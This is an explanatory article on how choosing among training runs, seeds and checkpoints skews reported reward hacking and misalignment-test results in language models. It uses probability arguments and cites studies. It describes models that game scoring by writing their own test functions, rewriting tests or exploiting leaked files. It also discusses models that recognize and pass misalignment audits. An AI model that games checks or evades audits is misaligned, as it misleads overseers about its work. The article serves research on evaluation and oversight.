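# How the choice of checkpoints, seeds and runs affects reported reward hacking and robustness

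## How many training runs become one reported result

Developers of language models usually start several training runs, save the model at many points in each, and publish or release only a few of the resulting versions. This selection matters most in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that do well on an automatic check, because such training is unstable and sometimes teaches the model to cheat on the check. A model's score in a research paper, or in the system card that a company publishes with a new model, therefore depends partly on which runs the developers left out.

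### Training by reward

A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, drawing each from probabilities that its parameters determine. Reinforcement learning changes those parameters in a loop. The model receives a task, such as a programming problem, and writes several answers, called rollouts. A scoring program gives each rollout a numerical reward. An update then shifts the parameters so that rollouts with above-average reward become more likely and the others less likely, and the loop repeats with new tasks.

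In *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, the scoring program for mathematics compares the model's answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For code it runs a set of test cases, and the developers tried two rewards: the share of tests that pass, or 1 if all pass and 0 otherwise. The weight of each rollout in the update is its reward minus the average reward of its group of G rollouts:

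A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G

If two of eight programs pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing program gets a weight of +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. These weights don't depend on how a program passed.

Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without doing the intended task. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides a clear example, using 992 programming problems. The prompt includes the name of the function that will evaluate the solution, run_tests(), but not its code. A model can write its own run_tests(), and the scoring program will run that one. The reward is 0.5 for code that compiles, plus 3 for code that passes either the real tests or the model's own. A wrong solution with a test function that checks nothing earns 3.5, the same as a correct solution. Once a few rollouts use this trick, the training updates make it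 more common.

Commercial models do similar things. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by a group that evaluates AI systems, describes models that modified the tests or the scoring code to raise their scores. Deng and colleagues could count the hacks in their experiment because they also ran every solution against the real tests. Most developers have only the checks they thought to write, and any hack those checks miss goes undetected.

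### From twenty runs to one row

Suppose a team has a new training method and enough computing time for twenty runs. A run is one execution of training with one recipe and one seed. The recipe is everything the team fixes beforehand except the seed: the starting model, the tasks and any planned order for them, the reward, and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters). The seed is a number that sets the random choices, such as how the program shuffles the data where the recipe leaves the order open. The team tries four learning rates with five seeds each. In its paper, the new method has one row in a table.

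The learning rate in that row will be the one that did best. This is normal practice, and *Olmo 3* describes it openly for the supervised training that came before reinforcement learning. The developers tried a range of learning rates, picked candidates by their scores on the evaluation suite, asked each candidate a series of "vibe-test" questions, then merged two models trained at different learning rates into one.

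Seeds can matter just as much. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained one model sixteen times on mathematics problems, with random rewards that didn't depend on whether its answers were right. Accuracy began at 13.5% and rose by 4.5 points on average, but the best run finished at 80%. Reporting only that run would make random rewards appear to raise accuracy by more than 66 points.

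Then the team has to decide when to stop training. The developers of Olmo 3 first released their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. They then continued the same run to 2,300 steps, stopped there for lack of computing power, and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 72.5 to 78.1, and the score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. The score on AlpacaEval, which rates chat answers, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. Other teams use early stopping, which means they end training or take an earlier version of the model because some measured quantity has begun to worsen. Deng and colleagues measure the accuracy of their recipes only up to the first step at which half the rollouts are hacks. This is sensible for comparing recipes, but it also excludes the hacked part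 of each run from the accuracy figure.

Each run produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at particular steps. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* that quality can differ drastically even between nearby steps. Practitioners commonly choose the checkpoint with the highest training reward, the one with the highest score on separate validation problems, or the last one. Some test them all. Choosing by training reward requires no extra evaluation, but reward hacking also raises that reward.

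Published rules differ a good deal in what they let through:

- *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) involves almost no choice. Its authors evaluate the last checkpoint of each of three seeds per method and give the mean and the spread.
- *PragReST* (2026) has a fixed rule, which its authors adopted to avoid hand-picking: take the checkpoint with the highest score on held-back problems. The score comes from the same automatic judge that gave the training reward, so if that judge had a blind spot, the rule would favour the checkpoint that exploited it best.
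- *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) gives the best checkpoint and an average over ten consecutive ones. The ten are normally the last, but the window moves back whenever its final success rate is more than 2% below the mean of the nine before it. A run that falls apart at the end can thus lose its ending from the average.

Nine of the twenty runs have gone wrong. Two stopped when their machines failed, one began producing gibberish, and in six the model plainly rewrote its tests. The team calls all nine "broken" and drops them. This step is the exclusion filter, and the whole procedure, written down or not, is the selection rule.

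*hacktrace* (2026) lists the outcomes of ten seeds of one recipe. Seven ended up hacking, passing between 90% and 100% of the tests visible to the model but under 2% of the full set. Two collapsed and passed nothing. The last, labelled "alive and honest", passed 8.3% of the visible tests and none of the full set. A researcher who filtered out the collapsed and hacking runs would be left with one run, and could truthfully report that it did not hack.

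The same table also shows why the choice of test matters, since most of these runs look nearly perfect on the visible tests. The reported metric, meaning the score that goes into the paper or system card, may share the flaw in the training reward. A held-out test, whose results were not used in training or selection, offers some protection if its scoring does not have the same flaw.

The imagined team has eleven runs left with ten checkpoints each, so it has 110 models to compare on several benchmarks. The row shows the results of one model on one or two benchmarks.

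### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists faced a version of this problem some years earlier. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed that flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data greatly raises the chance of finding an effect that does not exist. They used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices a study leaves open, which researchers can make after seeing the results. To demonstrate the problem, they ran a real experiment and reported a statistically significant finding that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger.

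They also simulated 15,000 studies for each of several situations, all with random data and no true effect. A test at the 5% level should give a false positive in one out of twenty such studies. The rate was 7.7% when researchers could add ten observations per group if the first result was not significant, 9.5% when they could choose between two outcome measures, 11.7% when they could control for gender, and 12.6% when they could drop one of three experimental conditions. It was 60.7% when they could do all four.

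These percentages come from significance tests on small groups of people and shouldn't be applied to training runs, but the mechanism behind them does apply. Simmons and colleagues blamed ambiguity about the right decision combined with the wish for a result, and explicitly not bad faith. Their example was reaction times, where researchers in about thirty articles had excluded responses as "too fast" by widely different standards, such as the fastest 2.5% or anything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Each standard was defensible, so researchers could choose any of them, and the definition of a "broken" training run is at least as vague.

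Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a test's error rate can suffer even when a researcher runs only one analysis. Some researchers fix all their decisions about exclusions and comparisons in advance, while others try many versions and report the best. Gelman and Loken think that most do something in between. They run a single analysis, but its details depend on the data, and other data would have led them to a different analysis that looked just as reasonable. These researchers can honestly say that they tried only one thing, but their error rate also depends on what they would have done with other data.

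In the imagined project, someone investigates a run that scored surprisingly low, finds a misconfigured setting and drops the run. This looks innocent, but they might not have searched as hard through the settings of a run that scored surprisingly high.

In *Perspectives on machine learning from psychology's reproducibility crisis*, Bell and Kampman (2021) apply the argument to machine learning, where researchers search over hyperparameters. They write that false positives are almost certain if the search space is large enough, and suggest that researchers could preregister their plans by publishing them before running the experiments. In *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, Gundersen, Coakley and colleagues (2023) collected 41 design choices from the literature that can lead to false conclusions, including random seeds and uneven tuning.

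Researchers can also select a lucky seed without realizing it. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier with 10,000 seeds and got accuracies from 89.01% to 90.83%, a gap that reviewers in that field would accept as progress. He points out that a researcher who keeps adjusting a model by trial and error draws new random numbers each time. Even if an adjustment has no real effect, the new run may score higher by chance, and the researcher keeps the version that scored well.

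### When the choice decides which model people use

The analogy with psychology is limited. A psychologist who picks a flattering analysis changes what the article claims but not the participants, whereas a developer who picks the seventh checkpoint of the twelfth run determines which of 110 candidate models reaches users, along with its good and bad behaviors.

This gives selection a defence that it lacks in psychology. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) discusses the defence under the name "seed hacking". If some seeds give better models, the argument goes, researchers may as well use the best, since what matters is arguably the model in use and not the models that someone could have trained. The paper rejects this argument for differentially private machine learning, where the privacy guarantee requires a truly random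 seed. Most language models carry no such guarantee, and for them the argument seems to justify releasing the best model, but it doesn't justify presenting that model's score as what the method normally achieves.

Choosing the best-scoring checkpoint can improve the released model much less than the spread between checkpoints suggests. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied training on worked examples, which is usually more stable than reinforcement learning. Within a typical run, the best and worst checkpoints were 3.5 points apart. But in 60 runs on mathematics, choosing the checkpoint by its accuracy on about 300 validation examples beat keeping the last one by only 0.01 points on new questions, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35.

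Other reasons for setting runs aside, such as machine failures and bugs, are good ones. A machine failure usually has nothing to do with the recipe, although a run can also crash because training itself went wrong, in which case the crash is a result. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early run with a bug, in which the model recovered the target code from copies left in its working environment. It did so in 12.33% of all its attempts at one group of coding tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The developers then removed the leaks and protected the test files. The flawed run doesn't belong in the results table, and because the paper describes it, readers still learn how often the hack occurred.

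Such a leak affects every run in the same environment, though, including those that look clean. Repairing the environment and restarting all the runs treats them alike, whereas dropping only the runs in which someone noticed a hack keeps others affected by the same leak.

### Three effects of selection

Suppose three of the eleven surviving runs contain hacks that the team's checks missed. Selection can then distort the reported row in three ways.

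The highest of 110 measured scores partly reflects the model's skill and partly luck that won't repeat. The amount by which the best score is expected to exceed a typical one depends on the number of candidates and how widely their scores vary. Retesting the chosen model on fresh questions corrects the score for that model, but it doesn't show what a new run of the same training recipe would give, because the chosen run may really be better than the others.

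Nine of the twenty runs hacked, six visibly and three not, but the paper describes a method with no known hacking. Users of the released model may not care about the other runs, but anyone who trains with the same recipe will see hacking at the rate the paper left out.

Filtering out visible hacks raises the share of runs with undetected hacks from three in twenty to three in eleven. The reported run is then chosen by score, and the effect of that choice depends on the reported metric. If the metric shares the flaw in the training reward, the three hacking runs have an advantage over runs that don't hack, and one of them may well be chosen. If the metric is sound, hacking doesn't raise the score, and choosing by score tends to exclude the hacking runs.

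Either effect can occur without the other. A team that detected every hack would never release a model with an undetected one, but it could still leave out of its paper how often the recipe goes wrong. If a team instead reported all twenty runs, it would disclose every hack it had detected, but it could still choose to release the one model whose cheating nobody had noticed.

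## What probability says about reporting the best or cleanest run

Suppose a training recipe always produces equally good models, so their measured scores differ only by chance. The best of ten scores will still overstate how good the models are, and basic probability gives the size of the error.

### The best of several equal runs

Let each run's score be μ + σZ, where μ is the recipe's average score, σ is the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical score lies from the average), and Z is a random draw from the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let Φ(z) be the probability that one draw falls below z. The best of n independent draws falls below z only if all n do, which has probability Φ(z)^n.

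A single run beats the average by 1.5 standard deviations or more about 7% of the time. The best of ten does so half the time, since 0.933^10 is about 0.5. Averaging over every value the best draw could take gives its expected lead over μ, in standard deviations:

m_n = ∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(n−1) dz

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. A computer evaluates this easily, and the result is 1.54 for n = 10 and 2.51 for n = 100. If σ is 2 points, reporting the best of ten runs adds 3.1 points on average, and reporting the best of a hundred adds 5.0. The first few runs do most of the damage, because even the best of two is 1.1 points too high.

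A team that tries its new method ten times and the old method once should therefore expect a lead of 3.1 points even if the two are identical. Averaging over seeds removes the problem only if the average includes all of them. The mean of the best three of ten runs is still 2.1 points too high. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) gives a general limit: the average of the top k out of n results exceeds the true mean by at most σ√(2 log(n/k)), where log is the natural logarithm.

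Significance tests don't help if the researcher chooses which result to test. Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, consider a researcher who evaluates a useless algorithm on N datasets and reports only one. The chance that at least one dataset shows a significant improvement at level α is 1 − (1 − α)^N, which is 64% for twenty datasets at the usual 5% level.

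The calculations above assume independent scores, but checkpoints from the same run are not independent. If every pair of candidates has correlation ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. If a team chooses among eleven runs with ten checkpoints each, the expected inflation is between 3.2 points, the value for eleven independent candidates, and 5.1 points, the value for 110.

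### Luck and lasting differences

Real runs do differ in quality. Split each score into the model's true skill and the luck of one measurement, and suppose that both follow bell curves, with standard deviations τ and ω. The total spread is then σ = √(τ² + ω²). If a run scores x, the best estimate of its true skill is

μ + (x − μ) · τ² / (τ² + ω²)

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula for the rewards of individual answers, and it also applies to runs. If τ is 1.6 points and ω is 1.2, the total spread is still 2, and true skill accounts for 64% of the variance. The best of ten runs scores 3.1 points above the recipe's average. On a retest with fresh questions, it should keep about 2.0 of those points and lose 1.1.

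If a company releases this model and reports its first score, it therefore overstates the model's performance by 1.1 points, an error that a retest would correct. The overstatement grows to the full 3.1 points if a researcher presents the same score as the method's performance.

Decision analysts use the term "optimizer's curse" for the loss on retesting. When someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, its true value is on average lower than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for a choice among three options, replacing figures in their 2006 paper that a simulation error had made too low. If the options are equally good, the average gap is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. It falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, 0.21 at two and 0.07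 at three. At three standard deviations, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 98% of the time, so estimation error rarely changes the choice.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) found that the inflation from reporting the best seed nearly disappeared with larger samples, while the inflation from choosing the best configuration shrank less. The experiments used simple classifiers on tables of data and measured AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. With samples of 50 rows, reporting the best of ten seeds inflated the score by 0.137, and choosing among model configurations by their test scores inflated it by 0.115. With 10,000 rows, on a smaller group of larger datasets, the inflation was 0.005 for seeds and 0.039 for configurations. The seeds had differed almost entirely by luck, but some configurations really were better than others.

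In reinforcement learning, lasting differences between runs probably explain more of the spread in scores. The best of the sixteen runs with random rewards described earlier finished at 80% accuracy, while the average was about 18%, and that gap is too large to come from measurement luck.

### Selection in bits and nats

Choosing a run is also a form of optimization, and information theory gives a way to measure its strength. Naming one of n runs takes at most log2(n) bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A choice among 20 runs carries at most 4.3 bits about what the team wanted, and doubling the number of runs raises that limit by one bit.

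The other measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, describes how far selection moves the distribution of runs. Each run has a probability under selection and a probability in a single random draw. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over selected runs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

For the best of n, let u be the fraction of all possible runs that score below a given run. For a random run, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, values near 1 are more likely, with density n · u^(n−1). The divergence is then

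KL = ∫ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

Always reporting a random run from the top 1/n of the distribution would shift the distribution of reported runs by exactly log n nats of KL divergence. Reporting the best of n runs shifts it by nearly one nat less, because the best run sometimes falls outside the top 1/n.

| Number of runs | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations | Lead in points, if σ = 2 | Bits, at most | Nats, at most |
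|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 1.40 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 5.91 |

The formula comes from work on best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. Many papers treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is an upper limit. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better one certain, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many possible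 outputs, each with its own reward, and the rewards vary continuously.

If scores with spread σ have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, shifting their distribution by K nats can raise the average by at most σ√(2K). With the best-of-n formula for K, as in Mroueh, the limit for ten runs and a spread of 2 points is 3.3 points, close to the actual average gain of 3.1. Russo and Zou replace K with the information that the choice of run carries about the noise. For the best of n equally good runs, that is log n nats, which raises the limit for ten runs to 4.3 points. When one candidate is clearly better than the rest, the noise barely affects the choice, and the limit on the bias falls toward zero.

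Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add a limit that depends on the quality of the scoring. In their model, a developer fits a scoring program to M comparisons between pairs of answers, and a given answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

More searching raises the first term in the braces but not the second, which rises only with more comparisons. They tested the predicted shape with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large model standing in for human judges, and that shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. A small benchmark probably limits the choice among runs in the same way. Beyond some number of candidates, its scores no longer distinguish them, and any further gain in the winning score is mostly luck.

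Training supplies far more information than these few bits. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) note that a pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit per sampled answer. They trained on 7,500 school mathematics problems, sampling four answers per problem in each of three passes, so the rewards could carry up to 90,000 bits. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that training on long chains of reasoning yields less than one bit per 10,000 tokens (pieces of text). That rate is low, but such training uses a great many tokens.

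These are upper limits, and a model may need to store much less. Morris and colleagues raised a model from 76% to 91% on the mathematics problems by training only 13 numbers, which occupy 208 bits. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained the same small add-on to a language model on worked examples and by reinforcement learning. At equal accuracy on three-digit addition, the add-on trained on worked examples stored about three times as much information specific to those examples. Even so, selecting among runs would take 2^208 runs to supply the 208 bits in Morris and colleagues' 13 numbers.

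KL is a poor measure for comparing how much optimization two different methods apply. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same reward, partly because a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward. They also warn that a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a lot while adding little KL.

Choosing which of n runs to report multiplies the probability that the reported run has a given property by at most n, because at least one of the n runs must already have it. A behavior that arises in one run in a million will therefore still be rare after selection among twenty runs, appearing in at most one reported run in 50,000. Training has no such limit, because its updates can spread a trick from a few rollouts to nearly all of them. But reward hacking is often not rare, and in those cases selecting among twenty runs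 can greatly change how often it appears in reported runs.

### Twenty runs and an imperfect check

A team trains twenty independent runs of one recipe, each with a 30% chance of ending in reward hacking. Its checks catch 80% of hacked runs and never flag an honest one. On average, fourteen runs are honest, 4.8 hack visibly and 1.2 hack without detection. The team drops the visible hacks and sees a hacking rate of 0% among the runs it keeps. The actual rate among them is

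0.06 / (0.70 + 0.06) = 7.9%

Now suppose the team reports the surviving run with the highest score, and undetected hacks always outscore honest runs. The reported run is then a hack whenever at least one of the twenty runs is an undetected hack. Each run has a 94% chance of not being an undetected hack, so the probability that the reported run is a hack is 1 − 0.94^20, about 71%. If the checks catch 95% of hacked runs, this probability falls to 1 − 0.985^20, about 26%.

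| Hacked runs that the checks catch | Hacks among surviving runs | Reported run is a hack: 10 runs | 20 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.9% | 46% | 71% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 2.1% | 14% | 26% | 78% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 3% | 6% | 26% |

When a team reports only its best run, additional seeds, usually a sign of rigor, make that run less trustworthy because each one gives the team another chance to find a high score.

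A team that picked one of its runs at random, without checks or scores, would release a hack 30% of the time. Filtering the runs with checks that detect 80% of hacks and then choosing the top score more than doubles that risk. The checks must catch about 94% of hacked runs before this procedure beats a random pick. The filter still helps, because choosing the top score without it would yield a hack 99.9% of the time. But choosing by score loses most of the filter's benefit, since a random pick from the runs that pass the filter would be a hack only 7.9% of the time.

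The calculation also assumes that the checks miss each hacked run independently. This is doubtful, because runs of one recipe often find the same trick, and a check that misses it once will probably miss it every time. In the extreme case, the checks either detect the trick in every run, with 80% probability, or miss it in every run, with 20% probability. The reported run is then a hack only about 20% of the time. But when the checks miss the trick, the team excludes nothing and sees twenty apparently clean runs, about six of which are hacked. The absence of exclusions is therefore weak evidence that the recipe doesn't produce hacks, unless the team knows which tricks its checks can detect.

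### Whether the metric shares the flaw

The 71% depends on hacks outscoring honest runs on the reported metric, which the team also uses to choose. One can write a run's score as

score = skill + b · H + luck

where H is 1 for a hacked run and 0 for an honest one, and b is the bonus that the metric gives to hacking. If the metric shares the flaw in the training reward, b is positive. If it lacks the flaw, b is zero, and hacked runs will score lower on average if they learned the trick at the expense of the task.

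The next table uses the same twenty runs and 80% detection rate. In it, honest and hacked runs each follow a bell curve around their own average, both with a spread of 2 points.

| Average lead of undetected hacks over honest runs | Chance that the reported run is a hack |
|---|---|
| 2 points behind | 1% |
| None | 8% |
| 2 points ahead | 27% |
| 4 points ahead | 51% |
| Always ahead | 71% |

The harm from choosing by score depends mainly on whether the metric shares the reward's flaw. Choosing the top score can cut the share of hacks from 8% to 1% when the metric lacks the flaw, but it makes a hack the most likely result when the metric has it.

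A sound metric protects the team from choosing a hacking run only if honest runs score higher on it. In the ten *hacktrace* runs described earlier, the hacking runs passed under 2% of the full tests, but the one honest run passed none, so choosing by full-test score would not have favored it. Luck also inflates the top score, even if that run is honest. With about fifteen surviving runs of equal skill, it is 3.5 points too high on average.

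Retesting the chosen run on fresh questions removes the luck term, but if the scoring has the same flaw, the hack still earns its bonus. The estimate of true skill from the previous pages then counts that bonus as skill. In Komiyama and Maehara's remedy, an inspector collects new results and compares them with the published ones. This exposes someone who picked lucky datasets, but it would not expose a hack that earns the same bonus on every dataset unless the inspector also changes the scoring.

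Russo and Zou give a general explanation of why changing the scoring helps. Bias depends on how much information the choice carries about the errors in the reported numbers, and a choice can depend heavily on the data without carrying any. For example, a biologist might keep the markers that vary most between samples and then report their average levels. For data that follow a bell curve, variance and average are independent, so this choice adds no bias. A team could likewise choose a run by a score that gives hacks no bonus and report a different score. If it instead chooses by training reward and reports a sound test, it may well release a hacked model, but the reported score will at least reflect any performance lost to the hack.

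The broader principle is Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They studied it with a large reward model that stood in for human judges and smaller ones that learned to imitate it. Choosing answers by the smaller model's score first raised the large model's score and later lowered it. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's score under best-of-n sampling followed

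R = d(α − βd)

with α and β fitted to the data. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. No training of the answering model took place in these best-of-n experiments, so selection alone can push past the point where a higher measured score means a better answer.

Normally distributed measurement error can't explain the fall, because under the formula for true skill given above, expected skill always rises with the score, though by less than the score does. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those the smaller model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it will keep preferring longer ones after length has stopped helping. An undetected hack has a similar effect on a choice among runs. Up to a point, a higher score indicates a more skilled model, but above that it mostly indicates a hack.

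Gao and colleagues selected from as many as 60,000 answers per prompt, which is about 10 nats of selection, whereas choosing among twenty runs is about 2. But in the example, undetected hacks already make up 6% of the runs, and raising their share to 71% takes only about 1.5 nats.

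## Whether filtering on a misalignment test is like training on it

A developer who finds that a model cheats can throw it away and train another, or penalize cheating in the reward so that training removes the behavior. Both methods favor models that pass the check for cheating, so both might favor models that cheat without being caught. Researchers disagree about whether the two methods are equally risky.

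The debate is mostly about misalignment, a broader fault than reward hacking. A model is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers intend. Tests for this may involve checking for cheating on coding tasks, putting the model in staged situations, or examining its internal workings.

### Retraining until a model passes

Alignment researchers have debated a thought experiment about filtering on a misalignment test since 2025. A developer has a long list of ideas for training a model. Only 10% of them produce an aligned model, and nobody knows which. A test passes 90% of the aligned models and fails 90% of the misaligned ones. However, a tiny change to the parameters of a model that fails would be enough to make it pass while still misaligned.

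Suppose the developer picks ideas at random, trains a model with each, and stops at the first model that passes. Of every 100 models, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass, while 90 are misaligned and 9 of those pass too. A model that passes is therefore aligned with 50% probability. Bayes' rule gives the same result in the form of odds:

odds after passing = (aligned share / misaligned share) × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned) = (10/90) × (0.9/0.1) = 1

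Suppose the developer instead penalizes failing the test in every training run. Making a misaligned model aligned may take a large change, but making it pass takes a tiny one, so training will probably make the tiny change. Almost every model then passes, the second ratio falls to about 1, and the chance of alignment stays near 10%. Unlike the 50%, which follows from the setup, this figure is a guess about how training behaves.

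The penalty is subject to Goodhart's law because it changes the models until the test's original error rate no longer applies. Retraining from scratch avoids this because the test doesn't influence any model before the developer applies it, so it still passes 10% of misaligned models, however many attempts came before.

Filtering still favors misaligned models that pass the test, but the effect is limited, as it is for any choice among finished runs. Since 18% of all models pass, filtering can multiply the share of any type of model by at most 1/0.18, or about 5.6. If 2% of all models recognize the test and always pass it, they make up 11% of the models that pass.

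A 50% chance of misalignment is still far too high for most purposes. If the model also passed a second, equally accurate test with independent errors, its chance of being aligned would rise to 90%. The developer would then have to train about eleven models on average to get one that passes both tests, instead of five or six to get one that passes the first.

### What the 50% depends on

The result holds only if a reasonable share of ideas work and the test is reasonably accurate. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, the odds that a passing model is aligned are 2 to 99, or about 2%. Passing five independent tests of this quality would raise the chance to 24%.

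It also requires that the ideas succeed or fail independently. Critics of the argument doubt this, since the same community produces most of the ideas, and alignment may turn out to be easy for nearly all of them or hard for nearly all of them. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. Each failed model is then evidence against the whole list:

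| Failed models before the first pass | Chance of alignment if ideas are independent | Chance of alignment if all ideas work or none do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.14% |

A developer who keeps trying until something passes will always end up with a passing model. In the extreme case, that model has a 10% chance of being aligned on average, the same as if there had been no test. The truth is probably somewhere between the two columns. Runs of a single recipe can end differently, as the ten *hacktrace* runs did, but they have so much in common that a failed run is evidence about the others. A team loses that evidence if it drops the run and forgets about it.

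The thought experiment has a pass mark, but developers often want the model with the highest score. Suppose the 2% of models that recognize the test also get perfect marks. As in the earlier example of twenty runs, the chance that the developer keeps one of them then rises with the number of models, from 33% with 20 models to 87% with 100. The chance is 11% when the developer accepts any model that passes.

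Passing the test is also much weaker evidence of alignment if each model gets several chances to pass. A developer might test ten checkpoints of each run and keep the first one that passes. If each checkpoint of a misaligned run has an independent 10% chance of passing, then 65% of misaligned runs have at least one that passes, as do practically all aligned runs. The chance that an accepted run is aligned drops from 50% to 15%. The real drop would be smaller because neighboring checkpoints usually behave alike.

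### Learning from failures

In the thought experiment, the developer learns nothing from a failed model and draws another idea. Real developers try to find out why the model failed. They may discover what causes misalignment, which improves their next idea, or only what the test detects.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that a held-out test can badly mislead even when nobody trains on it directly. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, and set half of them aside as the test. A simulated analyst looked for numbers that seemed to predict the label in the training half, kept those for which the test half agreed, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. Since the labels were random, no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%, but this one scored over 63% on the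 held-out test. The analyst had used the test only to accept or reject one number at a time, but across thousands of numbers these small decisions together inflated the score.

They also prove a limit on the damage. Suppose the test's questions are a random sample, and let β be the chance that they give a misleading result for a model that the developer chose without seeing earlier results. If the developer chooses the model after seeing earlier results that contain k bits of information, the chance is at most 2^k · β, because at most 2^k different histories could have led to the choice. After 19 pass-or-fail results, the limit is 524,288 times β. If the developer agrees in advance to retire the test once two models have failed it, only 191 histories are possible, and the limit falls to 191 times β. These are worst cases, and a developer who isn't trying to beat the test will usually do much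 less damage.

Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure that uses this. It compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns only the training score. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and after a fixed number of such cases it returns no more scores. In their experiment, the procedure prevented the false 63% score.

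Auditors could protect a misalignment test in a similar way by telling developers only whether a model passed. But developers who see no transcripts will find it harder to fix the problem. Limiting feedback also protects only against models that pass because of which questions happened to be chosen. A model that can recognize a whole type of question will pass new questions of that type too.

### Putting up bumpers

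Some developers intend to learn as much as they can from failures. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers*, by Sam Bowman, who works on alignment there, proposes a strategy named after the bumpers on a bowling lane. In this strategy, developers train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and audit it at several points with many methods at once. When an audit finds a warning sign, they look for the cause, for example by reading training logs or testing earlier checkpoints. They then rewind the training as far as needed, change what seems to have gone wrong, and train again.

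The loop ends when the audits find nothing more, or when the same failures keep returning and the developers need a different plan. Monitoring continues after release, and a serious warning sign restarts the loop. The essay gives Claude 3.7 as an early example. Tests on partly trained versions of the model found reward hacking on coding tasks. Changes to the training reduced it but didn't eliminate it, and Anthropic released the model anyway.

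Bowman expects this loop to finish after fairly few rounds, with a model that is very likely aligned. But each round also selects slightly for misaligned models that the audits miss. If a model passes only after many rounds, developers should worry that they have found one that evades the audits. Bowman thinks it plausible that developers could safely go through thousands of rounds if they had excellent versions of all the audits in the essay, but a handful could be too many with only two or three audits and some bad luck.

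The essay gives no calculation for these estimates, but simple arithmetic leads to similar numbers. Suppose every round produces a misaligned model, and each audit misses one in ten, independently of the others. Two audits together miss 1% of the models, so the chance of accepting a misaligned one is 5% within five rounds and 63% within a hundred. Six audits miss one in a million, and the chance is 0.5% within 5,000 rounds.

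However, the six audits may well share a weakness. If one in a thousand misaligned models can tell that it is being tested and behaves well in all six, the chance of accepting such a model within 1,000 rounds is 63%. This calculation also uses the same probability for every round, but the developers keep changing the training recipe in response to the audits, which may make later models harder to catch.

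Bowman suggests adding new audits late in the process, especially if there have been many rounds. The essay also calls for researchers to deliberately build misaligned models and test whether any can pass every audit. If one does, the audits need work, but if none do, that is only weak evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.
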